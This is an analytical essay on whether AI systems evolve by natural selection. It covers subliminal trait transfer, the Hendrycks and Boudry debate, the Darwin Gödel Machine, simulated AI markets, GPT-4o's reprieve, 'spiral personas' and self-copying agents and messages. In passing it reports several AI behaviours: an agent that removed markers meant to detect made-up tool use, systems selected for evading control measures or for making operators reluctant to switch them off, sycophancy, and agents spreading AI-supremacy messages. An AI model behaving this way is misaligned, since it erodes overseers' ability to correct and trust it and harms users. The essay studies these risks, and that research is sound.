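*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can also pass from a judge to a student through the judge's scores. A developer who uses one model to grade another may therefore transmit hidden traits along with the intended standard. The transfer can change during training because the student's writing changes. In one experiment, the reward pushed the average of the numbers a student wrote from 9.5 to between 3 and 6, where the scores no longer favoured the trait in the same way.

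Students don't always copy their teachers' traits faithfully, either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied teachers with preferences for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion. Students' preferences for similar colours rose together at first, but later in training red and scarlet gained more than vermilion, and the teacher's own preference gained less than related ones. The trait changes in a consistent direction as it is passed on, as in the invented community that turned "dar-ta" into "day-ta".

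Whether transmission through training data counts as horizontal depends on who the hosts are. If a company distils its old model into a successor for the same customers, traits pass along one line of hosts, as in vertical transmission. If a rival company trains on the old model's published answers, traits reach new hosts whether or not the first company's customers did well. Traits visible in the text can pass to any model that learns from it, while hidden traits seem to spread mainly between models with the same base, which often come from the same developer or the same published weights.

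The route can favour harm only if selection also acts on it. Suppose half of all models have one trait and half have another, and models with the first put twice as much text into later training data. If each new generation of models picks up the traits in proportion to that text, the first trait reaches 67% of models, then 80%, then 89%. It would spread this way even if the extra text came from users who felt compelled to post a model's answers in ways that harmed them. Developers could stop this by filtering their data or training against the trait, though filtering works poorly on traits that don't show in the text.

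The subliminal learning experiments show heredity, one of Lewontin's conditions for this kind of selection. They don't test differential reproduction, because the researchers decided which teachers generated the data and how much each student received.

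## Whether competition between AI developers amounts to natural selection

AI companies compete for customers and tend to withdraw systems that few people use. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that such competition among companies and armies will subject AI systems to natural selection and make them selfish. His critics accept that this competition exists but doubt that it works the way selection does in nature.

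### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Companies and armed forces compete, and each adopts whatever AI works best. Those that hold back lose ground. Over time they hand more decisions to AI systems and drop human checks, because checks cost time and money.
2. AI systems vary. Users adapt them to different jobs, and some users set looser limits than others.
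3. Later systems retain features of earlier ones. Developers modify old systems, reuse their designs and training data, and imitate rivals.
4. Some systems spread further than others.
5. Selfish traits help a system spread, so they become more common.

Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it makes a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to. He compares a system instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second has every option the first has, plus some that will occasionally give it an advantage. He also imagines two systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is inconvenient. People will switch off the first more often. A system could also survive by making its operators depend on it for their wellbeing.

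Hendrycks expects this to happen fast because the amount of change depends on the number of generations, and AI systems that modify their own code could go through many in a day. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he points to the history of the field. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they have much less insight into today's language models, which developers prefer because they can do more.

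In that history, developers gave up transparency for performance. Engineers chose the new methods for their results, so the history isn't evidence that the systems became better at spreading at people's expense. The first four steps are easy to grant because they add little to Lewontin's conditions. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth, which holds only if nobody reliably penalises selfish systems. Hendrycks thinks competition will stop people from reliably penalising them.

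### What the breeders want

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

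On this view, Hendrycks's argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. He establishes that AI meets the minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, and then draws a conclusion that is reliable only for selection without a breeder. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but think the resulting traits depend crucially on whether there is a breeder.

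Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive and sycophantic. It warns that such systems will reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions.

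Market competition complicates the comparison with dogs, because it may produce an outcome that no company wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Safety standards for nuclear power also rose, though critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken them. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

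These cases refute the idea that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A plane crash is public, kills the airline's own customers, and prompts an investigation that usually finds the cause. If a chatbot gradually made its users more isolated, there might be no event to investigate, and the users might rate it highly. Heavy regulation also produced much of the safety improvement in both industries, so they show what competition does under strict rules.

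Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. Advanced AI has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, whereas they largely can for a reactor. Developers also don't understand the inner workings of their systems. Boudry and Friederich argue that neither difference would favour selfishness in particular. Wide use means that many people test a system against many requirements. Breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding heredity, and some of their experiments went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but their lack of understanding didn't make selection blind.

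Boudry and Friederich concede Hendrycks's conclusion for feral AI, meaning systems that copy themselves without human supervision. They would expect such systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems competed for computing power and money over many generations. They can't rule out that someone will release feral systems by accident or on purpose. But they add that an intelligent system free of human control might plan its own development, in which case its evolution still wouldn't be blind.

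### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper's abstract, quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines "evolvable AI" as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

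One of the paper's examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chose which programs should do well, and parasites evolved among them, followed by parasites of the parasites. But Tierra ran in a closed environment that its operators could shut down.

The distinction closely matches the one between domestication and ferality, so the two sides agree on much. They disagree about how close AI is to an ecosystem. Boudry condensed a longer essay into a commentary in PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in July in *Reply to Boudry*.

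Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control, whereas users, hobbyists and rival companies all influence which AI systems spread. A company may select for docility, and a platform that uses its model may then select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that most breeding in history had no central control either. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a plan, often without realising that they were selecting. He thinks that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one type.

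Whether competition between AI developers amounts to natural selection depends on what the groups choosing among AI systems have in common. Suppose many groups want different things from AI systems, but each is slightly more likely to keep an engaging one, so that the odds in favour of engaging systems rise by 2% every round. The groups' other preferences push in different directions, while the shared preference multiplies the odds about sevenfold in 100 rounds. Dog breeders similarly produced many sizes and coats, but nearly all of them preferred dogs that didn't bite them. If nearly all companies that use AI profit from keeping people engaged, AI systems could still converge on being engaging, even with many groups selecting them.

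Boudry would not count this as blind selection. He compares engagement-seeking AI to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and attributes the harm to people who wanted profits. This fairly explains where the trait comes from, and it also means that domestication by sellers does little to protect buyers.

A second disagreement is over whether selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Animal breeders mostly selected for traits such as milk or wool, which don't affect whether people can control the animal. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, which makes it easier for a system to deceive people and escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster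 without becoming harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate doesn't come with ability and would have to be programmed or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are a poor test because skill at chess doesn't help a system deceive an operator, whereas the ability to write software and understand people could. Still, the argument from intelligence mainly supports a greater ability to escape, which is different from a tendency to try. Selection itself could produce that tendency. According to the institute's summary, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

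Selection can spread a trait quickly. If a control measure removes 99% of ordinary systems in each round but only 90% of those with some evasive trait, and the survivors multiply to fill the gap, the ratio of evasive to ordinary systems grows tenfold each round. Starting from one system in a thousand, evasive systems would make up about 1% of the population after one round, 9% after two and half after three. This happens only if the next generation descends from the survivors. A company that keeps its own master copy and retrains it does not need to breed from them.

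The two sides also interpret the evidence on deception differently. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that current models already show deceptive competence. Boudry thinks that most of this comes from models continuing a story in the way the prompt suggests, and that companies respond to deceptive behaviour by training against it. In *What Does AI Want?*, he goes further and says that whether a deployed model spreads doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is hard to reconcile with his point about companies. If they reject or retrain models that they catch deceiving people, a model that avoids getting caught has a better chance of lasting, which is the situation in Harris's result on deception. Boudry could reply that retraining changes one model and leaves no population of honest and deceptive rivals, which is mostly true today.

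In their reply, Müller and colleagues emphasise that evaluators can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, or phenotype, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million tests. At 100 million uses a day, the failure would occur about 100 times daily.

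Boudry accepts that evaluators will probably judge AI systems by their outward behavior and that this carries some risk, but points out that breeders have always worked this way. The reply from Müller and colleagues gives good reason to worry about testing, but less reason to think that AI is undergoing natural selection, because a failure that nobody sees doesn't help a system spread. Selection would make such failures more common only if they were linked to something that evaluators or users reward.

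Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible damage is irreversible. Boudry objects that this principle has done harm, for example when countries suspended a Covid vaccine over a small risk of blood clots. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so they disagree less about policy than about theory.

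### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is moving towards an ecosystem. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. They ran 80 rounds, each producing a new agent in four steps.

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers have a better chance, especially if they have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
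2. The parent examines the record of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. It writes the improvement into a copy of its own code. The underlying language model doesn't change.
4. The new agent takes a set of coding tests. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The best agent solved 50% of the problems on the SWE-bench benchmark, compared with 20% for the original. On the Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better tools for editing files and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

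This process includes both selection and guided change. Agents with better scores tend to have more offspring, which gives a selection term. The parent also alters each offspring to fix a weakness, and these changes go in the transmission term. Zhang and colleagues tested a version with no archive, in which each agent built only on the latest working one. This left a single line of descent, with almost nothing to select among. That version did worse, so having a choice of parents contributed to the result.

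But the researchers wrote the rule for choosing parents, and Boudry notes that they also chose the benchmarks. No agent could change the rule or bypass it to obtain computing power. This is a breeder scenario by the PNAS paper's own definition, because people still controlled which variants reproduced, even though the agents had taken over producing them.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This gives them more influence over variation. An ecosystem would require something else, such as agents that pay for their own computing power with what they earn, so that no one has to approve their copies.

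Breeder control doesn't ensure a good result either. This system produced the agent mentioned earlier that removed the markers for detecting made-up tool use. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour over the generations.

Borderline cases like this one suggest that two categories may be too few. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how evolvable deployed systems are, alongside existing checks on capability and bias.

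### Strong selection in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which AI agents could go bankrupt and successful ones were copied. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each round, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

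Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fines but was charged one unit for every token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In a neutral version with no money, rewritten copies of other agents replaced two randomly chosen agents each round.

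| Condition | Agents replaced per round | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 0.74 | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 1.99 | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 2 | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

These rules made selection severe. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt after five rounds, while one that wrote 160 lasted 17 rounds. Under the fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, all the agents at the end descended from just one of the original 20.

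In the market that charged for tokens, wrong answers became more common even though they paid the same as right ones. Agents that worked through a problem step by step were more accurate but wrote more, so selection against long answers also removed the accurate agents. Evolved prompts included "Do not write a single word". The loss of accuracy is the kind of side effect that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear from selecting for intelligence, although here the link between accuracy and length was well known in advance.

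In the neutral version, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance. If it is real, the model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more careful, which is a transmission effect. Some of the 57-point rise in the market with fines might then also have come from rewriting, although that market replaced far fewer agents. The fall to 10% in the other market is stronger evidence of selection, because it went against any tendency toward more careful prompts.

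Pilgrim and colleagues call their design deliberately minimal. Real customers would usually stop paying for wrong answers they noticed, and a real company would rewrite a failing prompt before going bankrupt. The experiment shows that a market can shape AI by selection when bankruptcy is quick and no one intervenes, but not how often actual markets meet those conditions.

### How strongly real markets select

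Economists have measured something close to this for ordinary businesses. When an industry becomes more productive, its existing producers may have improved, or better producers may have replaced worse ones. A standard way to separate the two is

change in average productivity = Σ s × Δp + Σ Δs × (p − P) + Σ Δs × Δp + effect of entry and exit

Here s is a producer's initial share of the industry, p is its initial productivity, P is the industry's initial average productivity, Δ is the change over the period, and Σ sums over all surviving producers. The first term measures improvement within producers and resembles the transmission term of the Price equation. The second measures growth by producers that were already better than average and resembles the selection term. The third measures the contribution of producers that both improved and grew, or did neither.

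Suppose two factories have equal shares and productivities of 100 and 80. Each improves by 5, and the more productive one's share grows to 60%. The average rises from 90 to 97. Improvement accounts for 5 points of that rise, and the shift in shares accounts for 2.

In a 2001 study, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan applied this method to American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. Output per unit of all inputs combined rose by about 10%. Improvement within plants accounted for 48% of the rise, and the entry and exit of plants for 26%. The shift towards plants that were already better contributed −8%, and the combined term contributed 34%. Improvement within plants accounted for 77% of the rise in output per hour of work.

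Replacement can matter more than this. Richard Disney, Jonathan Haskel and Ylva Heden found in 2003 that entry, exit and changing market shares explained about half the growth in output per worker in British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992, and 80% to 90% of the growth in output per unit of all inputs combined. Foster and her colleagues later found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in American retail during the 1990s came from new stores replacing much less productive ones.

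So markets can select strongly, at least over a decade. But much of the replacement took place inside companies. In Britain, companies with several plants closed their bad ones and opened better ones, and in American retail a large part of the shift was between stores of the same company. An executive who closes a weak store and opens a better one is selecting deliberately, as a breeder does. Figures for plants and stores therefore overstate how much change came from the failure of whole companies.

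No comparable figures exist for AI, but several features of the industry suggest that the replacement of one company by another plays a smaller role. Only a few developers make leading models, and they copy one another's methods, so selection has little variation to act on. A developer whose product is losing customers can also retrain it or release a better one within months, long before the company would fail.

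A trait can spread faster when developers copy it and retrain their models than when customers switch products. In an invented example, five developers have equal market shares, and their chatbots score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for how dependent they make their users. If the most addictive chatbot takes five percentage points of the market from the least addictive, the average score rises by 0.02. If the other four developers notice its success and retrain their chatbots to close half the gap to its score, the average rises by 0.1, even if market shares stay the same.

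This is probably the best case for Hendrycks, who counts imitation as a form of retention. Competition gave the developers their reason to change, and they copied the trait that sold. If one counts the leading chatbot as a partial parent of its imitators, as the extended Price equation allows, some of the 0.1 counts as selection. Disney and his colleagues likewise found that competition encouraged improvement within surviving plants. But the imitators chose what to copy, whereas wild organisms can't choose what they inherit. The imitators could have copied the leader's accuracy without the features that made its users dependent, and a law against those features would have changed all their products at once.

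Competition could therefore make AI worse for people even with little natural selection, if developers who fear losing customers deliberately build what sells. Hendrycks's warning about companies cutting corners doesn't depend on the Darwinian part of his argument. The transmission-mode argument requires natural selection because it predicts traits from the number of copies that variants leave.

### GPT-4o and its users

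GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, comes closer than most AI systems to having survived because people were attached to it. Its warm manner made it popular. In April 2025 an update made it so flattering that OpenAI went back to an earlier version within days. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The excess flattery therefore came from training.

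On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some compared the loss to losing a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It also made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints that the new model was too formal. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, despite renewed protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that feedback from people who preferred it had shaped the personality of later models.

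In a minimal sense this was differential survival. GPT-4o's warmth made people fight to keep it, and it ran in ChatGPT for about six months longer than OpenAI had planned. Hendrycks had predicted that systems could last by making people reluctant to turn them off. The episode also counts against Boudry's view if one extends that view from deception to other behaviour, since how GPT-4o treated its users affected how long it lasted.

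GPT-4o's reprieve is a weak case of evolution by natural selection. Users' attachment to the model may not fully explain the reprieve, because OpenAI made some other withdrawn models available to paying customers at around the same time. Survival alone also produced no new variants. GPT-4o influenced later models mostly through OpenAI's decision to make them warmer, which is guided change. And OpenAI kept control throughout, since it could restore the model when customers complained and remove it when few still used it.

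The protests may have mattered much more by changing what OpenAI built next than by keeping GPT-4o available. As a rough illustration, if GPT-4o has a warmth score of 1, every other ChatGPT model scores 0, and GPT-4o gets 0.1% of use, then keeping it available raises the average warmth that users encounter by 0.001. Making the other models warmer by 0.05 would raise the average about 50 times as much.

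## Selection among open models, AI personas and self-copying agents

If natural selection already shapes AI strongly anywhere, it is most likely to do so among models with published weights, chatbot characters that users pass to one another, and agents (language models with tools that let them act on a computer) that copy themselves. No single developer controls how many copies of these exist or when they are replaced, whereas a company that runs its own model decides both.

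| | Open-weight models | Personas | Self-copying agents and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit copied | A model's weights | A prompt or file that brings out a character | A few text files, or a message between agents |
| Source of variation | Fine-tuning and other deliberate changes | Rewriting by users and chatbots | Rewriting by agents |
| Heredity | Clear, but offspring change in consistent directions | Not measured, and many personas may arise without copying | High for exact copies, lower for paraphrases |
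| Generations so far | Usually one or two, at most nearly 40 | Unknown | At least ten in experiments, rarely more than one outside them |
| What selects | People choosing which model to adapt | Users choosing what to share, and how chatbots respond to it | Other agents' responses, access to computers and, in experiments, researchers |
| Route | Horizontal, by download | Mostly horizontal, through posts | Horizontal, by message or upload |

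### Models that anyone can modify

Many people who modify published models share the results on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed the records of 1.86 million models on the site, many of which name the model they came from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were direct offspring, and only two of those had offspring of their own.

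To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared the short descriptions stored with each model, which list details such as its licence, languages and task. They counted two models as similar if their descriptions shared many terms, especially rare ones. Fine-tuned models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and a model resembled its parent more than its grandparent.

However, siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were usually more alike than parent and offspring. Random changes would make siblings less alike than parent and offspring. Suppose a parent has 100 traits, and ten of them change in each of its two offspring. Each offspring then shares 90 traits with the parent. The two offspring share only about 81 with each other if the changes are random, but all 100 if the same ten traits change in the same way. The Hugging Face families look more like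 the second case.

Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases where one model was derived from another. Laufer and colleagues could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of these changes ran in the same direction, compared with about half if the changes were random. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. Derived models also tended to support fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long as the parent's.

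Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to market pressures and developers' habits. But the trends are differences between parent and offspring, so they belong in the transmission term, which a market can affect without any variant leaving more copies. Some of the change doesn't need a market. About 30% of derived models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which probably comes from fine-tuning software.

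Models also differ enormously in how many offspring they have. The records contained about 191,000 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and about 120 million pairs of siblings, which works out to an average of about 1,250 siblings per fine-tuned model. A few parents must therefore account for a large share of all offspring. Only about 41,000 of the fine-tuned models had a recorded grandparent. Most lines stopped after one or two generations, though a few ran to nearly 40.

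With so few generations, small advantages can't build up. Selection on open models is therefore mostly a single choice among popular base models that companies designed and trained. People may choose a base model because it works well or because they have heard of the company that made it.

To estimate the selection term for licences, someone would have to check whether models with permissive licences have more descendants than the rest. Comparing parents with offspring doesn't show this. The descriptions also contain almost no information about harm to users, the trait that matters most for the transmission-mode argument. Two models with identical descriptions could differ considerably in how much they harm users, so measuring harm would require testing the models themselves.

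### Personas that spread through users

In 2025 some people came to believe they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot, and began posting on its behalf. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes cases found by searching by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez called the characters "spiral personas" because they kept returning to spirals, recursion and machine consciousness. Some seemed harmless or even helpful, but Lopez judged most of them parasitic, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs.

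Two kinds of text could carry a persona to a new conversation. A "seed" is a prompt that brings out a character of this type, and users published many of them. A "spore" is a longer record of a particular persona, which lets a user resume it later or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and found that they worked about half the time. Users also founded forums for their personas and posted long manifestos, some explicitly meant for the training data of future models.

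Seeds and spores could in principle evolve, since people copy them, alter them and share some more than others. But much of the evidence suggests that GPT-4o produced the personas directly. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, days after an update to the model. The great majority of cases began with GPT-4o, and activity fell when OpenAI removed it in August. Many users also reached the same themes separately, and some were upset to find what they took for their own insights in other people's posts.

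Suppose GPT-4o produces 1,000 personas a month without any seed, and each persona leads, through posts and seeds, to an average of 0.2 more the following month. The total settles at 1,250 new personas a month, 250 of them from copying. If the company then withdraws the model, the monthly number of new personas falls to 250, then 50, then 10. If each persona led to 1.2 others instead, the number would keep growing without the model. The decline after August looks more like the first scenario, though Lopez still found some new personas and people still working on seeds.

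Lopez's observations don't show how much copying mattered, because they don't trace which seed led to which persona and so give no estimate of how many copies each variant left. They also come from people who posted, so they probably miss quiet, private and possibly beneficial personas and may overstate how harmful the personas were. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025 across several platforms. That suggests the phenomenon was real and fairly widespread, but the count doesn't show which personas descended from which.

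One reader of Lopez's post objected to the word "parasite". If people think they are helping a conscious being in distress, the reader argued, posting its messages is misguided altruism, and predicting which messages spread requires knowing why people pass them on. Another replied that claims of AI consciousness will spread well whether or not they are true. Both can be right, because selection requires only that people copy some texts more often than others, while predicting which texts they will copy requires understanding their motives.

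### Applying transmission mode to personas

Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* predicts that personas which spread through posts will do more harm than those in a long private relationship, because the first kind needs its user to function only long enough to post, while the second needs the user to keep coming back. Douglas applies the same reasoning to two more routes. A persona that spreads through training data needs someone to upload its text once, so what happens to that person afterwards doesn't affect its spread. When AI systems pass a persona directly to one another, nothing selects against harming people.

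The prediction about long relationships needs an extra step, because a persona that stays with one user for years has survived but hasn't reproduced. It leaves descendants only if the user starts it again elsewhere, such as by carrying a spore from an old model to its replacement. That would resemble vertical transmission, because the persona stays with the same host and benefits from the host's continued wellbeing. If the user never does this, selection can still favour harmless personas through survival, but no new variants arise for it to act on.

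Douglas also lists ways the comparison could fail. Personas can mix freely, which blurs their lines of descent. Developers replace the underlying models within months and can train against the personas. And a language model, unlike a tapeworm, can reason about how to persuade someone.

One commenter builds on the last difference and argues that "economic parasitism" is a better description than evolutionary parasitism. On this view, a capable AI system with goals can exploit people, cooperate with them or leave them alone, whichever serves its goals at the time. How it spread would then be weak evidence of how it will behave. For example, an agent that passes between strangers might treat them all well because it needs their help, while another might turn on a family it has served for years when that became useful.

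Douglas answers that planning and selection can work together, as they do in human culture, where people often follow a useful custom without knowing why it works. Selection can also produce results that no AI system would plan. If developers became good at detecting deceptive intentions, personas with sincere beliefs that happened to spread well would still pass their checks.

The two views make different predictions. If selection matters most, harm should depend on the copied text, and seeds from fast-spreading lines should harm users more than other seeds do, even on the same model. If choice matters most, a persona's behaviour should change with its situation, whichever seed it came from. The economic view fits a long-running agent with memory and money better than a character in a chat window, because the character usually can't find out what happened to its copies.

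### Spiral personas in late 2026

*Persona Parasitology* predicted that strains would become distinct within about a year, with some suited to long relationships, some to Reddit and some to people with no interest in mysticism. If the phenomenon still looked just as uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. Single personas using several transmission routes at once would count against the comparison with parasites.

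Reports published since then don't describe any such split. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on reporting by *The Verge*, describes a single doctrine that in September 2026 still combined the Spiral, consciousness, AI rights and a duty to spread the word. Followers tried to spread it through newsletters, books, websites and custom chatbots at once, and some seemed to be writing for future training data. Many of their accounts got little or no response, and few people picked up the doctrine.

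This evidence is thin. Brinsa's account draws largely on Lopez, so it may describe the personas of 2025 rather than later ones. Reports also differ on whether the movement is growing. According to Loupia's August 2026 headline, it is gaining followers, but the article's count is for 2025. One commenter under *Persona Parasitology* thinks new cases largely stopped when GPT-4o disappeared, and a moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk had the impression that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number.

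The faster personas reproduce, the more their continued uniformity counts against selection. A variant with a 10% advantage needs roughly 48 generations to rise from 1% to half of the population. About 87 weeks passed between the start of April 2025 and early December 2026, which is long enough at one generation a week but allows only about 20 generations at one a month. Douglas says much the same, adding that differentiation will be slower if the affected population stays small.

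Strong selection could also produce uniformity, if one strain drove out all the others. But the winning strain should then be spreading, and most of the evidence suggests decline. The simplest explanation is that one model was unusually prone to producing these characters, copying added somewhat to their number, and most of them faded when the model was no longer available.

### Agents that copy themselves

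An agent that copies itself can spread without a user posting anything. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, points out that OpenClaw, a popular free program for running agents, stores what is distinctive about each agent in about 50 kilobytes of text. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much, but an agent that calls a commercial model over the internet needs to copy only the text. According to the post, current agents can already do the technical part of copying themselves.

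An agent that can copy itself does not necessarily evolve by natural selection. If a user tells an agent to set up a second copy, there are then two agents, but nothing has been selected. Selection requires sustained copying, in which agents leave on average at least one successor before someone shuts them down or their money runs out. With an average of 0.8 successors, a founding agent has about four descendants in total before its line ends, whereas with 1.2 it has about 38 living descendants after 20 rounds. Selection also requires Lewontin's three conditions to hold.

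The post predicts that variation will follow easily once agents are spreading. An agent changes its own files whenever it adds a note to them, and it can usually still function afterwards, so new variants would appear all the time. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the model that does its reasoning. If the model's developer retrains it, every agent that uses it changes at once. The developer can also refuse to serve such agents. An agent could escape this control by switching to an open model, although according to the post, only the most sophisticated models at the time could keep an agent going for long.

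*Personality Self-Replicators* compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, which are costly but don't threaten civilisation. Boudry also compares self-copying AI to computer viruses. Viruses show that a lot of copying can take place with very little evolution. They have spread between computers for decades, against the owners' wishes and under constant pressure from antivirus software. But they usually copy themselves exactly, and a random error is more likely to break a program than to improve it. People write most of the new versions. In 2021 police forces from eight countries shut down the servers behind a malicious program called Emotet, and within a year it was spreading again. That kind of recovery depends on criminals who want the program back.

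The Tierra simulation shows what can happen when software also varies without a programmer. The ecologist Thomas Ray started it around 1990 with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The system introduced occasional random errors, and when memory filled up it deleted mostly old and faulty programs. Soon some 45-instruction programs had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. If copying time is proportional to length, such a parasite makes 16 copies in the time its host makes nine. Resistant hosts followed, and then programs that captured the processor time of any parasite that tried to use them. One line shrank to 22 instructions and could still copy itself unaided.

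So exploitation can arise in software even though nobody wants it and nothing in the software has intentions. A parasite in Tierra could use any program close enough in memory, related or not, so the route was horizontal. But Ray had to design a programming language in which random changes often leave a working program, because in ordinary languages they seldom do. Agents' files may be closer to Tierra than to computer viruses in this respect, because a language model can follow an instruction after someone has reworded it.

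### Mind viruses

*Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues) found that when language models exchange text only with themselves or one another, text that causes a model to reproduce it tends to evolve. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text could spread among agents that have tools, files and other work to do. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes an agent pass it on.

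In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers instructed one of them to promote a cause, such as whale welfare or the supremacy of AI over humans. Whale welfare spread on every model tested. AI supremacy spread on some, including Gemini 3 Flash, whose agents abandoned their work for it, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the instructed agent could reach only one teammate, the idea usually spread no further than that teammate. So much of the apparent spread was one agent persuading several others directly, which is a single generation of transmission.

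The second experiment tested longer chains. An agent carrying the virus and a fresh agent each had ten turns to write to the other, and then the researchers erased both conversations. Only files survived, so the virus persisted in the new agent only if that agent had saved it to a file. That agent then met another, and so on. In the tests of messages that asked for a specific action, such as leaving an advertisement in a file, the first agent infected 61% of those it met. Later agents infected 55% of those they met if they had stored the text in the file that they load at the start of every session, and 17% if they had stored it in any other file.

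About 88% of infected agents used the first kind of file, so the average was roughly 50%. An agent would therefore have to meet more than two others for such a message to keep spreading. That is sustained copying, at least in a simple setting where agents have little else to do. When infected agents had programming tasks, they often worked on those and didn't pass the message on.

Selection also occurred, but Papadopoulos and colleagues did most of it themselves. From a pool of nine messages, they kept the three that spread best over two meetings. A language model then wrote three new versions of each, and they repeated the process for up to 14 generations. This is breeder selection for spreading. In longer runs without that breeding, they found some evidence that messages adapted through selection, so a small Darwinian effect may also exist.

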